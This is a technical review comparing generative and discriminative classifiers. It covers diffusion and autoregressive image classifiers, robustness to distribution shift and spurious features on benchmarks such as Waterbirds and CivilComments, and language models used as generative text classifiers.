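A model that can draw a yellow sphere next to a grey cube should be able to tell that scene from a grey sphere next to a yellow cube, a kind of distinction CLIP has trouble with. Li and colleagues tested this on Winoground, a benchmark of paired captions that use the same words in a different order. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5% and the OpenCLIP model that shares its text encoder scored 33.0%, compared with 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. Clark and Jaini tested whether models could identify which of two colours in a picture belonged to a given shape. Imagen was right 73% of the time, Stable Diffusion 59% and CLIP 53%, where guessing gives 50%. No model beat chance at identifying which colour was on the left or right.

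A larger study, *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis et al., 2025), was less favourable. It tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and five CLIP models on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-m), did best at judging positions, but CLIP usually did better on other tasks, especially counting. SD3-m generates complex scenes much better than the earlier versions, yet it averaged 39% across the tasks, compared with their 43%.

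To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had each version generate images from the same prompts, removed the incorrect images by hand, and tested whether each version could match the rest to their prompts. All three did well on their own images and worse on those of the other two. SD3-m lost the most accuracy, between 33 and 40 points on tasks involving two objects, colours or positions. The position result is less reliable because the older versions produced only 25 correct images for that task. Even so, such a large drop on images from closely related generators shows that SD3-m is sensitive to distribution shift as a classifier.

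Much of SD3-m's poor performance comes from the noise levels. With very little noise, it reconstructs the image almost regardless of the prompt, so all prompts score about the same. When the noise is very heavy, it follows the prompt but overwrites the image. In some tasks on images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0, SD3-m got no answers right at more than half of the noise levels.

Jeong's group then learned new weights for the noise levels from 5% of each dataset, with another 5% for validation. SD3-m's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects and from 30% to 42% on a test of positions. The gain was larger for datasets that looked less like the pictures SD3-m generates, while the older versions gained little. This method is effective and needs little data, but it requires labelled examples from every new domain, which a robust classifier should not need.

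Sudakov and colleagues found that averaging over more noise samples at each noise level brought no noticeable improvement on ImageNet. More samples reduce only the random error in the score, and even without that error the score may favour the wrong class. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) mentions newer methods that optimise the noise instead of drawing it at random, and notes that research on diffusion classifiers has concentrated on accuracy and largely neglected systematic bias.

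### Faster classifiers from autoregressive generators

An autoregressive image generator first converts an image into a sequence of tokens, each of which is an entry from a fixed codebook. It then predicts every token from the earlier ones and the class y, which gives the log-likelihood of the token sequence directly:

log p(x|y) = Σₙ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y)

One pass through the network is enough for each class, while a diffusion classifier typically needs 100 to 250.

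Chen and colleagues built a classifier from VAR, a generator that produces a coarse version of an image and then finer ones. They found that its likelihood was unstable and that noise too faint to see changed 69% of an image's tokens. Averaging the likelihood over ten slightly noisy copies of the image raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% on 100 ImageNet classes and from 36.0% to 40.4% on sketches. Their final classifier, which also uses the coarse versions to eliminate unlikely classes, came within 1 point of DiT on ordinary photographs with 89 times less computation, but scored 34.0% on sketches against DiT's 53.7%. Since a normalizing flow also did badly on sketches, they attribute DiT's robustness to its training on noisy images rather than to the generative objective.

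Sudakov and colleagues found that an autoregressive classifier does better than DiT under distribution shift. It uses RandAR, a generator that can predict an image's tokens in any order. For each class, they average the image's log-likelihood over 20 random orders. All models in the table were trained on ImageNet. For DINOv2, a strong discriminative model that learns features without labels, they added a linear classifier.

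| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Gaussian noise | JPEG | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 34.5% |
| DiT | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| VAR, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 25.9% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 8.3% |
| RandAR, 20 orders | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 23.3% |

RandAR is slightly less accurate than DINOv2 on ordinary photographs but 4 to 15 points more accurate on renditions, sketches and noisy images. This is better evidence of robustness to shift than DiT's result on ImageNet-A, because it covers several kinds of shift and the two models are similar in size and were trained on the same images. However, RandAR is compared with one strong discriminative model rather than a fitted curve, and it trails DINOv2 by 11 points on ImageNet-A.

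The result also counts against the explanation that Chen's group gave for DiT, because RandAR is not a diffusion model. Its training does add some noise to the compressed images, but a smaller version trained without that noise did equally well on sketches. The number of orders mattered far more. The smaller version classified 28.9% of sketches correctly with one random order and 40.9% with 20. A similar model that always reads from left to right and top to bottom classified 30.1% correctly.

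Diffusion classifiers and RandAR both average over many incomplete views of an image. Diffusion classifiers hide part of the image with noise, while RandAR predicts each token from a different set of neighbours each time. Sudakov's group observed that with a single token order, the model tends to rely on a few details of the object, while combining 20 orders brings out its whole shape. This averaging may be what helps under distribution shift, although nobody has tested this across both families.

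Accuracy also depends on how the 20 likelihoods are averaged. Averaging them before taking the logarithm estimates log p(x|y), while averaging the log-likelihoods gives a lower bound. Using the bound classified 81.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the direct estimate. Sudakov's group suggest that the bound works better because the model was trained on it.

RandAR is up to 25 times faster than DiT, but classifying one photograph with 20 token orders and 1,000 classes still takes 20,000 sequence evaluations. Smaller versions were also trained from scratch on other kinds of shift, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) applies this approach to spurious features.

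These tests cover distribution shift but not deliberate attacks. The step that replaces each part of an image with the nearest codebook entry has no usable derivative, so an attack would need at least BPDA for that step and gradients averaged over the random orders.

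## Spurious features: generative classifiers on five distribution-shift benchmarks

The tests on shifted versions of ImageNet measured how much accuracy a classifier loses, but did not show which misleading features caused the loss. To address this, Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak trained both kinds of classifier on five benchmarks where shortcuts that work in training can fail in testing, and reported the results in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). The generative classifiers did better on the shifted data in all five.

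### Why learning can stop at the shortcut

In Waterbirds, one of the benchmarks, the task is to classify the bird in a picture as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), the benchmark's creators pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird is the core feature, which should determine the label. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

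A discriminative network can learn to label most of this training set correctly from the background alone. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the network's log-odds for label 1. The loss on one picture is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), and its gradient with respect to f(x) has size 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))). When the network gives both labels equal probability, f(x) is 0 and the gradient has size 0.5. Once the background has raised y·f(x) to 5, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient has size 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Pictures from the majority groups then contribute almost nothing to learning what a waterbird looks like. The minority pictures still have a large loss, but a large network can memorise them from incidental details.

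A generative classifier has to predict the whole image. A model that has learned only backgrounds can predict the water but not the beak or the feet, so it still makes large errors. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a generative classifier must therefore learn the core features eventually, and that it will then give more weight to whichever features agree most consistently with the label. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) support the first part of this argument with theory in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, showing that the denoising objective encourages a more balanced representation of the data, while a similar network trained to classify concentrates on components that are easy to learn.

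However, the generative loss rewards a model for describing the bird but does little to reward it for connecting that description to the label. In the flows that Fetaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, perfect knowledge of the label would have shortened the description of an image by only 0.03%. So only experiments can show whether a generative model links the right features to the class.

### The benchmarks and the models

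| Benchmark | Task | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | The background stops predicting the bird |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender stops predicting hair colour |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | Slides come from a hospital not used in training |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Images come from later years, and regions differ in number |
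| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mentions of a demographic group stop predicting toxicity |

In CelebA, blond men are a minority group with only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, according to Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Li, Kumar and Pathak report worst-group accuracy for every benchmark except Camelyon17, for which they report average accuracy at the new hospital.

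For images, they trained latent diffusion models with 395 million parameters, using the default settings for image generation. These models classify images the same way as the Stable Diffusion classifier, but with class labels instead of prompts and 100 draws of noise per label. For text, they trained a small language model with the same architecture as Meta's Llama, replacing the usual start-of-text token with a token for the text's class. One pass per class then gives the text's log-likelihood under that class, as with the autoregressive image generators.

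The discriminative baselines were ResNets of three sizes for images and, for comments, an encoder transformer, which reads a text as a whole. Besides standard training, Li, Kumar and Pathak tried three methods meant to counter shortcuts without requiring anyone to identify them in advance. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one network to be biased and uses its mistakes to guide a second. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. Class balancing draws training examples equally from every class.

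They chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, with each class weighted equally. Many studies of shortcuts instead tune their methods on worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

### Results

Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary test data, then accuracy on the shifted data or the worst group, in percent.

| Benchmark | Standard | LfF | JTT | Class balancing | Generative |
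|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

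The generative classifier has the highest second number in every row, but its lead over the best baseline ranges from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to 0.5 on CelebA. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a 0.5-point lead amounts to about one photograph. Class balancing alone raises a ResNet's accuracy on this group from 50.5% to 68.9%. That ResNet is also 3 points more accurate than the generative classifier on ordinary photographs, which makes it the better choice for CelebA based on this table.

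The Waterbirds lead is large partly because the baselines are weak. Researchers normally start from networks pretrained on other data, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does with ResNet-50 and BERT. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every classifier from scratch so that differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison. This is fair to both sides, but their 32% does not indicate how well a discriminative classifier can do on Waterbirds.

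On Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW, the generative classifier was also the most accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers take this as a sign that it overfits less.

### Effective robustness or a better classifier

To look for effective robustness, Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted ordinary accuracy against shifted accuracy for all their training runs.

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie further up the same trend line as the discriminative ones. Their higher accuracy after the shift is expected from their higher in-distribution accuracy, so they have no effective robustness on these two benchmarks, even though Waterbirds shows the largest improvement in the table.

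The generative classifiers lie above the trend on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where results are noisy. They also lie above it on Living-17 and Entity-30, two extra benchmarks whose training and test images show different subtypes of each class. The effect is much stronger on Entity-30.

Effective robustness does not make a classifier the best choice, as the class-balanced ResNet on CelebA shows. The image plots also give little information about variation between training runs, because all the points for a diffusion classifier are checkpoints from one run.

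### Checks on other explanations

The diffusion model has 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, so size could explain the results. However, larger ResNets did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW the only increase that helped was from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101. On CivilComments, the generative model had fewer parameters than the discriminative one (42 million vs. 67 million). Making the generative classifiers larger improved both kinds of accuracy on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a smaller model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

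Pretraining is harder to rule out because the diffusion models work on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. The researchers replaced this encoder with principal component analysis, a simple linear compression fitted to small patches of each dataset's images. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly on CelebA, from 69.4% to 71.1%, and accuracy at the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect. That is true across the three datasets, but on Waterbirds the encoder accounts for about 18 points of the 46.5-point lead, leaving about 29.

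They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. It improved on CelebA but did not reach the generative classifier's effective robustness. A test on Waterbirds would have been more informative, since ImageNet includes many kinds of birds and the ResNets trained from scratch did so badly there.

The paper tested data augmentation only indirectly. The ResNets were trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, and some of the discriminative models for Living-17 and Entity-30 used stronger augmentation or adversarial training, but the generative classifiers kept their advantage. The paper leaves open how generative classifiers could use complex augmentations such as Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. A blended image has no single class to condition the model on.

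Another possibility is that learning to model text gives a network better features, regardless of how it classifies. To test this on CivilComments, the researchers moved the class marker from the start of the text to the end, so that the same architecture learned p(x) from the text and p(y|x) from the marker. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when the network learned only to predict the marker and 61.4% with the marker at the start. Modelling the text therefore helped only when the network predicted the text from the label.

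They also measured the gradients during training on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, and the gradient from minority examples started high and then declined. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these grew slightly. This matches the shortcut argument, but it doesn't show that the lasting gradient helps the model learn about toxicity. It could come from any word that the model still predicts poorly.

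Users can also inspect what a generative classifier has learned by generating images with it. On CelebA, Li, Kumar and Pathak generated an image from the same starting noise at several points in training, and the last image showed a blond man. They infer that the model had weakened the link between gender and hair colour. Good classification doesn't require good images, however, since the classifier reached 90% class-averaged accuracy while its images still had obvious flaws. Validation loss was a better guide to accuracy than image quality. Accuracy rose as the loss fell, and on Waterbirds it dropped when the model began to overfit.

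The main practical limit is computation, which the paper calls "currently impractically high" for these classifiers, especially the diffusion-based ones. A two-class image task takes 200 network evaluations per image. FMoW has 62 classes and takes 8,200 evaluations per image, with 100 draws for each class and 400 more for each of the best five. The text classifier needs only two evaluations.

### A linear model with one shortcut

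To find out when the generative route helps, Li, Kumar and Pathak studied artificial data with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability ρ and −yB otherwise, so B is its scale.
- The noise features follow Gaussians with mean 0 and have nothing to do with the class.

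They set ρ to 0.9 and σ to 0.15. The core feature alone is then enough to classify almost perfectly, since each class mean lies 6.7 standard deviations from the boundary at zero.

Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with separate means μ₊ and μ₋ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so a feature gets less weight the more it varies within a class. With unlimited data, the noise features get no weight, and the influence of the shortcut relative to the core feature is

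B·w_spu / w_core = σ² (2ρ − 1) / (4ρ(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.9 this is 2.22σ². When the shortcut points to the wrong class, LDA is right only if the core feature points to the correct class by more than this amount. At σ = 0.15 it is 0.05, while the core feature is typically about 1, so the shortcut hardly ever causes an error. The scale B does not matter, because a larger B also raises the variance that LDA divides by.

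The discriminative classifier is logistic regression without regularization. On linearly separable data, gradient descent leads it to the max-margin solution, which has the smallest squared weights ‖w‖² that satisfy y·wᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example. Minimising ‖w‖² favours memorising. In the main experiment there are 1,024 noise features with variance 0.36, so each example's noise vector has length about 19.2. A weight of 1/19.2 along that vector is enough to classify the example and adds only 0.0027 to ‖w‖². Since random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, memorising 32 examples adds about 0.09, whereas using the core feature alone takes a weight of about 1 and adds about 1. Minimising ‖w‖² also favours features with a large scale, since a shortcut with B = 3 needs a weight of only 1/3.

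In the experiment, LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on ordinary data. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, and was about equally accurate on the majority and minority groups. Logistic regression relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. With 16 examples and over 1,000 features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so LDA needs a substitute such as a pseudo-inverse, and the choice of substitute may affect this result.

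When the researchers raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority data, because the core feature in the formula must now outweigh 0.8 instead of 0.05. With unlimited data, LDA therefore misclassifies 37% of minority examples, while a classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify 5%.

Part of this failure comes from LDA's assumptions. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time should contribute log 9, or 2.2, to the log-odds. LDA treats this two-valued feature as Gaussian and gives it 4.4, twice as much. Logistic regression makes no such assumption and, with unlimited data, converges to the exact value. It would then misclassify 16% of minority examples and 2.5% of all examples, compared with 37% and 3.8% for LDA. As Xue and Titterington argued about much older comparisons, the result depends on how well the generative model's form fits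 the data.

LDA can also fail when the core feature is clean, if the shortcut is reliable enough. At σ = 0.15, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases LDA's minority error to only 0.2%, but at ρ = 0.995 the error reaches 79%. Li, Kumar and Pathak kept ρ at 0.9, so their experiments do not show this failure.

They varied B and the noise for three values of σ, using 32 training examples, and recorded which method performed better. With strong noise, LDA was better on both ordinary and minority data, because the discriminative classifier, logistic regression, overfits to the noise. With weak noise, logistic regression was better on both. With intermediate noise and a prominent shortcut, logistic regression was better on ordinary data and LDA was better on minority data.

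They then placed the five benchmarks in these regions. Waterbirds and FMoW resemble the region where the generative method wins on both, CelebA and CivilComments resemble the one where each method wins on one, and Camelyon17 lies near the border. But they assigned each benchmark by its results, because B and the noise are hard to measure in photographs. The comparison therefore only describes known outcomes, and a user cannot rely on it to choose a kind of classifier in advance.

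### Getting the same preference from a discriminative classifier

Holstege and colleagues studied almost the same data in 2026 and found that a discriminative classifier can also largely ignore the shortcut. They first whitened the data, transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Whitening removes the advantage of large-scale features and requires no labels or knowledge of the shortcut.

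Their data add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the shortcut as well as to the core feature. Write r for 2ρ − 1, the correlation between shortcut and label. They prove that when the noise features outnumber the examples and both numbers grow, the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives the shortcut, relative to the core feature, an influence of

rσ² / (1 − r² + σ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, this is about 0.02. It is never zero, so whitening reduces reliance on the shortcut without removing it.

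LDA's weights for the same data are given by exactly the same expression. In this setting, the preference for consistent features comes from adjusting for how much the features vary, and a classifier can do that without modelling p(x|y). LDA makes this adjustment automatically, while logistic regression needs the extra whitening step. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples, and still helped greatly when there were more. The result covers only linear classifiers, so it does not show that whitening would match a diffusion model on photographs.

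### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Bayes' rule uses every feature that carries information about the class, so even a perfect generative model will use a shortcut. How much this matters depends on how the shortcut compares with the core feature in the training data.

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, tested a case where the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. They sorted MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match the label 90% of the time in training, and reversed the relationship in the test set.

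| Classifier | Accuracy, same colours as in training | Accuracy, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| VAE with a classifier, trained together | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| VAE first, classifier afterwards | 89.7% | 11.4% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% |

Both ordinary VAE models relied on colour even more than the discriminative network did. They are hybrids that predict the label from the VAE's latent vector, but Yang and colleagues report that classifiers with a separate density for each class did just as badly.

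This is what Bayes' rule predicts. The colour changes the log-odds by log 9, or 2.2, and the digit by log 3, or 1.1, so the colour determines the prediction whenever they disagree. A perfect model of the training distribution would score 90% with the usual colours and 10% with reversed ones. The preference for consistent features protected LDA at σ = 0.15, but it hurts here because the shortcut is the more consistent feature.

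Chroma-VAE avoids the problem by training a classifier on only part of the latent vector. That part tends to store the shortcut, since colour takes little information to encode and predicts the label well. A second classifier then uses the remaining part, which still describes the digit, and its accuracy comes close to 75%, the best any classifier can do from the digit alone. The method suits simple shortcuts, and Yang and colleagues doubt it would work as well when the shortcut is a whole background, as in Waterbirds.

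Rare inputs can also be difficult for generative classifiers trained on far more data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pretrained diffusion classifiers are significantly less accurate in regions where the training data were sparse.

### A contrary result on CivilComments

The most direct challenge comes from Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026). In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, they object that LDA has an exact formula suited to Gaussian data, while logistic regression searches for its weights step by step, so the comparison mixes the effects of the objective and the fitting procedure. They repeated it on similar data with two small neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters), both trained by gradient descent. The generative network, MADE, predicts each feature from the class and the earlier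 features.

MADE had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative network throughout, and more data did not fully close the gap. As the number of noise features rose to a maximum of 64, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. A pair of transformers showed the same pattern. These results show that a generative objective is not enough to prevent shortcuts. They are weaker evidence that the objective itself causes the failure, because the noise features have the same distribution in both classes and their contributions cancel in a well-fitted model. MADE's near-chance accuracy therefore indicates that it estimated the densities badly, whereas LDA handled 1,024 such features.

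Kasa and colleagues also tested language models, on film reviews with an artificial shortcut and on CivilComments. The table shows their CivilComments results, for models with about 120 million parameters, alongside those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. Every model was trained from scratch. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Classifier | Li, Kumar and Pathak | Kasa and colleagues |
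|---|---|---|
| Encoder transformer, discriminative | 90.6 / 53.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 |
| Language model, label after the text | 91.7 / 35.4 | 92.1 / 54.0 |
| Language model, label before the text (generative) | 79.8 / 61.4 | 90.0 / 36.7 |

In the first study, the generative model is best and putting the label after the text is worst. The second study reverses these positions, and the generative model trailed the encoder at all four sizes tested. For every type of classifier, worst-group accuracy differs by at least 11 points between the studies, more than the generative model's 8-point lead over standard training in the first.

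The generative model's low ordinary accuracy in the first study may explain part of the disagreement. The smallest generative model of Kasa and colleagues had an accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, the scores a classifier gets by labelling every comment non-toxic. The generative model of Li, Kumar and Pathak scored only 79.8%. If about 11% of their test comments are also toxic, at least 9% of the test set must be harmless comments that their model wrongly flagged. A classifier that flags more comments also catches more of the toxic ones, including toxic comments about Black people, the minority group in their gradient measurements. This can raise worst-group accuracy even if the classifier is no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

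How each group chose its models may have contributed. Li, Kumar and Pathak gave both classes equal weight, which rewards catching toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its frequency, which favours the non-toxic majority. But each group applied its rule to its discriminative models too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

A fairer test would vary each classifier's threshold for flagging a comment and compare worst-group accuracies at the same ordinary accuracy. Neither research group did this. If a discriminative classifier adjusted to 79.8% ordinary accuracy also reached 61% on its worst group, the generative advantage on CivilComments would disappear.

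## Language models as generative text classifiers

The two CivilComments studies reach different conclusions about whether a generative language model resists shortcuts. Since 2017, researchers have also compared generative and discriminative text classifiers on small training sets, new classes, reworded prompts and random noise. They have rarely tested deliberate attacks, which are the main focus of the research on images.

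### Scoring the text under each label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the label comes before the text, the model predicts each token from the label and the tokens before it, and log p(x|y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, as in the autoregressive image classifiers. The classifier computes this sum for each label, adds log p(y) and picks the label with the highest total.

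Suppose a film review reads "Slow but gripping", each word is one token, and positive and negative reviews are equally common.

| Token | Probability if negative | Probability if positive |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| gripping | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Product | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The log-likelihoods are −14.7 and −13.1. The review is five times as probable under "positive", so that label gets a probability of 83%.

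This sum is the model's exact log-probability for the token sequence, so the classifier does not rely on a lower bound, as a VAE does, or on random noise, as a diffusion classifier does. Because tokens are discrete, the result is a probability rather than a density, and Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on the choice of coordinates does not apply.

However, the length of the text dominates the score. Training reviews in IMDb, a film-review dataset, average 314 tokens, while the label in a two-class task carries at most one bit of information. The flows on CIFAR-10 have the same imbalance. Most of the summed log-probability cancels when the classifier compares labels, but the model's errors may not. If a model wrongly favours one label by 0.05 nats per token, the error adds up to 1.3 nats over 25 tokens and 15.7 nats over 314. An error of 15.7 nats turns even odds into more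 than six million to one. Dividing the score by the length makes the classifier less confident, but it cannot change which of two equally common labels scores higher.

### Recurrent networks in 2017

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches using LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. On each of six datasets with 115,000 to 1.4 million training texts, the discriminative LSTM beat the better of two generative versions by 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points. With only 5 to 1,000 examples per class, on all but one dataset, a generative LSTM did better in almost all cases. Ng and Jordan had proved the same pattern for linear classifiers.

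The generative models did far better when the classes arrived one at a time and the models could not revisit earlier ones. After training on ten Yahoo question topics, the discriminative LSTM was 10.0% accurate, no better than chance, because it had learned to predict whichever topic came last. The generative versions reached 68.5% and 70.5%.

The design of this comparison favours the generative models. One version trains a separate language model for each class, so the order of the classes cannot matter. The other shares most of its weights between classes, but Yogatama and colleagues first trained those weights on all the texts, without labels, including texts from the later classes.

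They also withheld the labelled examples of one class and described every class by a word vector for its name. The discriminative model never predicted the hidden class. The generative model at first found only about 1% of the hidden class's documents, so they added the model's own predictions to its training data. It then found 54% to 83% of them in AG News, a news dataset with four topics, but between almost none and 53% in the Yahoo data. They acknowledge that a discriminative model could also do well if given those extra examples.

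In another test on AG News, documents from a topic missing in training tended to have a lower p(x) than the others, which would help a detector identify them. In contrast, flows trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher p(x) than CIFAR-10 images. The AG News result is only a tendency on one dataset.

Pretrained encoders soon reduced generative classifiers' advantage on small training sets. In *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a generative classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another by scoring the second sentence given the first and a label. On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, it beat the pretrained encoder BERT by 50.6% to 47.4% with 100 examples per class. BERT led by 70.1% to 60.6% with 500 examples per class, and by 90.6% to 82.2% with all the data. But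 the generative classifier had no pretraining apart from its word vectors, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the type of classifier.

### Noisy-channel prompting

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* by using one pretrained model, GPT-2 Large, for both approaches. They express each label as a phrase, such as "It was great" or "It was terrible". Direct prompting scores a label by the probability of its phrase given the review, while channel prompting uses the probability of the review given the phrase. The name comes from machine translation, where "noisy channel" models apply Bayes' rule in the same way.

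The experiments used 11 datasets, 16 training examples, four sets of label phrases and several random draws of the examples. Each cell in the table gives average and then worst-case accuracy over these choices, in percent. In the first two rows, the direct method corrects for phrases that are common in any context. Prompt tuning learns a few vectors that precede the input and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

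| Method | Direct | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50.5 / 43.6 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| Examples in the prompt, best variant | 55.8 / 43.6 | 58.9 / 50.8 |
| Prompt tuning | 48.4 / 29.5 | 61.7 / 53.0 |
| Retraining the output layer | 57.7 / 47.1 | – |

The channel method's main advantage is stability. Among the methods without tuning, the corrected direct prompts had the highest best-case accuracy on most datasets, so someone who knew the best wording in advance would often prefer them. But 16 examples are too few to identify that wording reliably.

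Channel prompt tuning was also insensitive to imbalanced labels. On two film-review datasets, it beat fine-tuning the whole model when fewer than a quarter of the training examples were negative. Part of this advantage comes from the prior Min and colleagues use, which treats all labels as equally common and so suits these balanced test sets, while a direct model learns the skewed proportions of the training data. Duplicating the rarer examples helped the direct models, but they remained sensitive to the imbalance.

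When the training examples for a two-class task contained only one of the labels, every tuned direct model scored about 50%. Channel prompt tuning reached 85.5% on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. The direct prompt scored 80.3% there without tuning, so the knowledge of the missing label came mostly from pretraining, and direct tuning destroyed it.

The channel method also performed better under a change of domain. When Min and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, channel prompt tuning beat every direct method except on TREC, a dataset of question types. Between similar sentiment datasets, it did almost as well as when trained on the target dataset.

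These advantages apply to very small training sets. In tests on four of the datasets, retraining the output layer beat channel prompt tuning at 64 examples, and with the full training data, direct prompt tuning beat it too.

The stability does not seem specific to GPT-2, which is now an old model. *Gen-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) used fuller label descriptions with six families of open language models, and reports higher accuracy than zero-shot and few-shot baselines and less sensitivity to prompt wording. Even so, most users ask language models for the answer directly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* suggests generative classification for tasks such as code completion and reasoning, but only as future work.

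### Transformers trained from scratch

*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of newer architectures. It covers five designs in three sizes, trained from scratch on nine datasets, using from 128 examples up to the full training set. Only the language model with the label before the text computes p(x|y). The other four predict the label from the text: an encoder, a language model with the label at the end, a masked language model (which learns to fill in hidden tokens), and a text diffusion model (which learns to restore texts with more and more tokens hidden).

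With 12 layers, the generative model and the diffusion model beat the encoder on small training sets, and the masked model was best on large ones. With one layer, all the models performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the encoder kept improving with more data. The advantage of generative classifiers on small training sets therefore depends on a large enough network.

Kasa and colleagues tested robustness by deleting a growing share of each text's tokens at random or replacing them with random ones. The table shows the share at which a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had fallen by 10%, so higher values mean greater robustness.

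| Noise and model size | Encoder | Label first (generative) | Label last | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 12 layers | 51.1% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Deletion, 6 layers | 47.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Replacement, 12 layers | 32.2% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Replacement, 6 layers | 37.8% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |

The generative model trails the encoder in every row, though some gaps are tiny. All the figures are consistent with noise levels measured in steps of 10 points and averaged over nine datasets. If they were computed that way, a gap of 1.1 points amounts to one step on one dataset.

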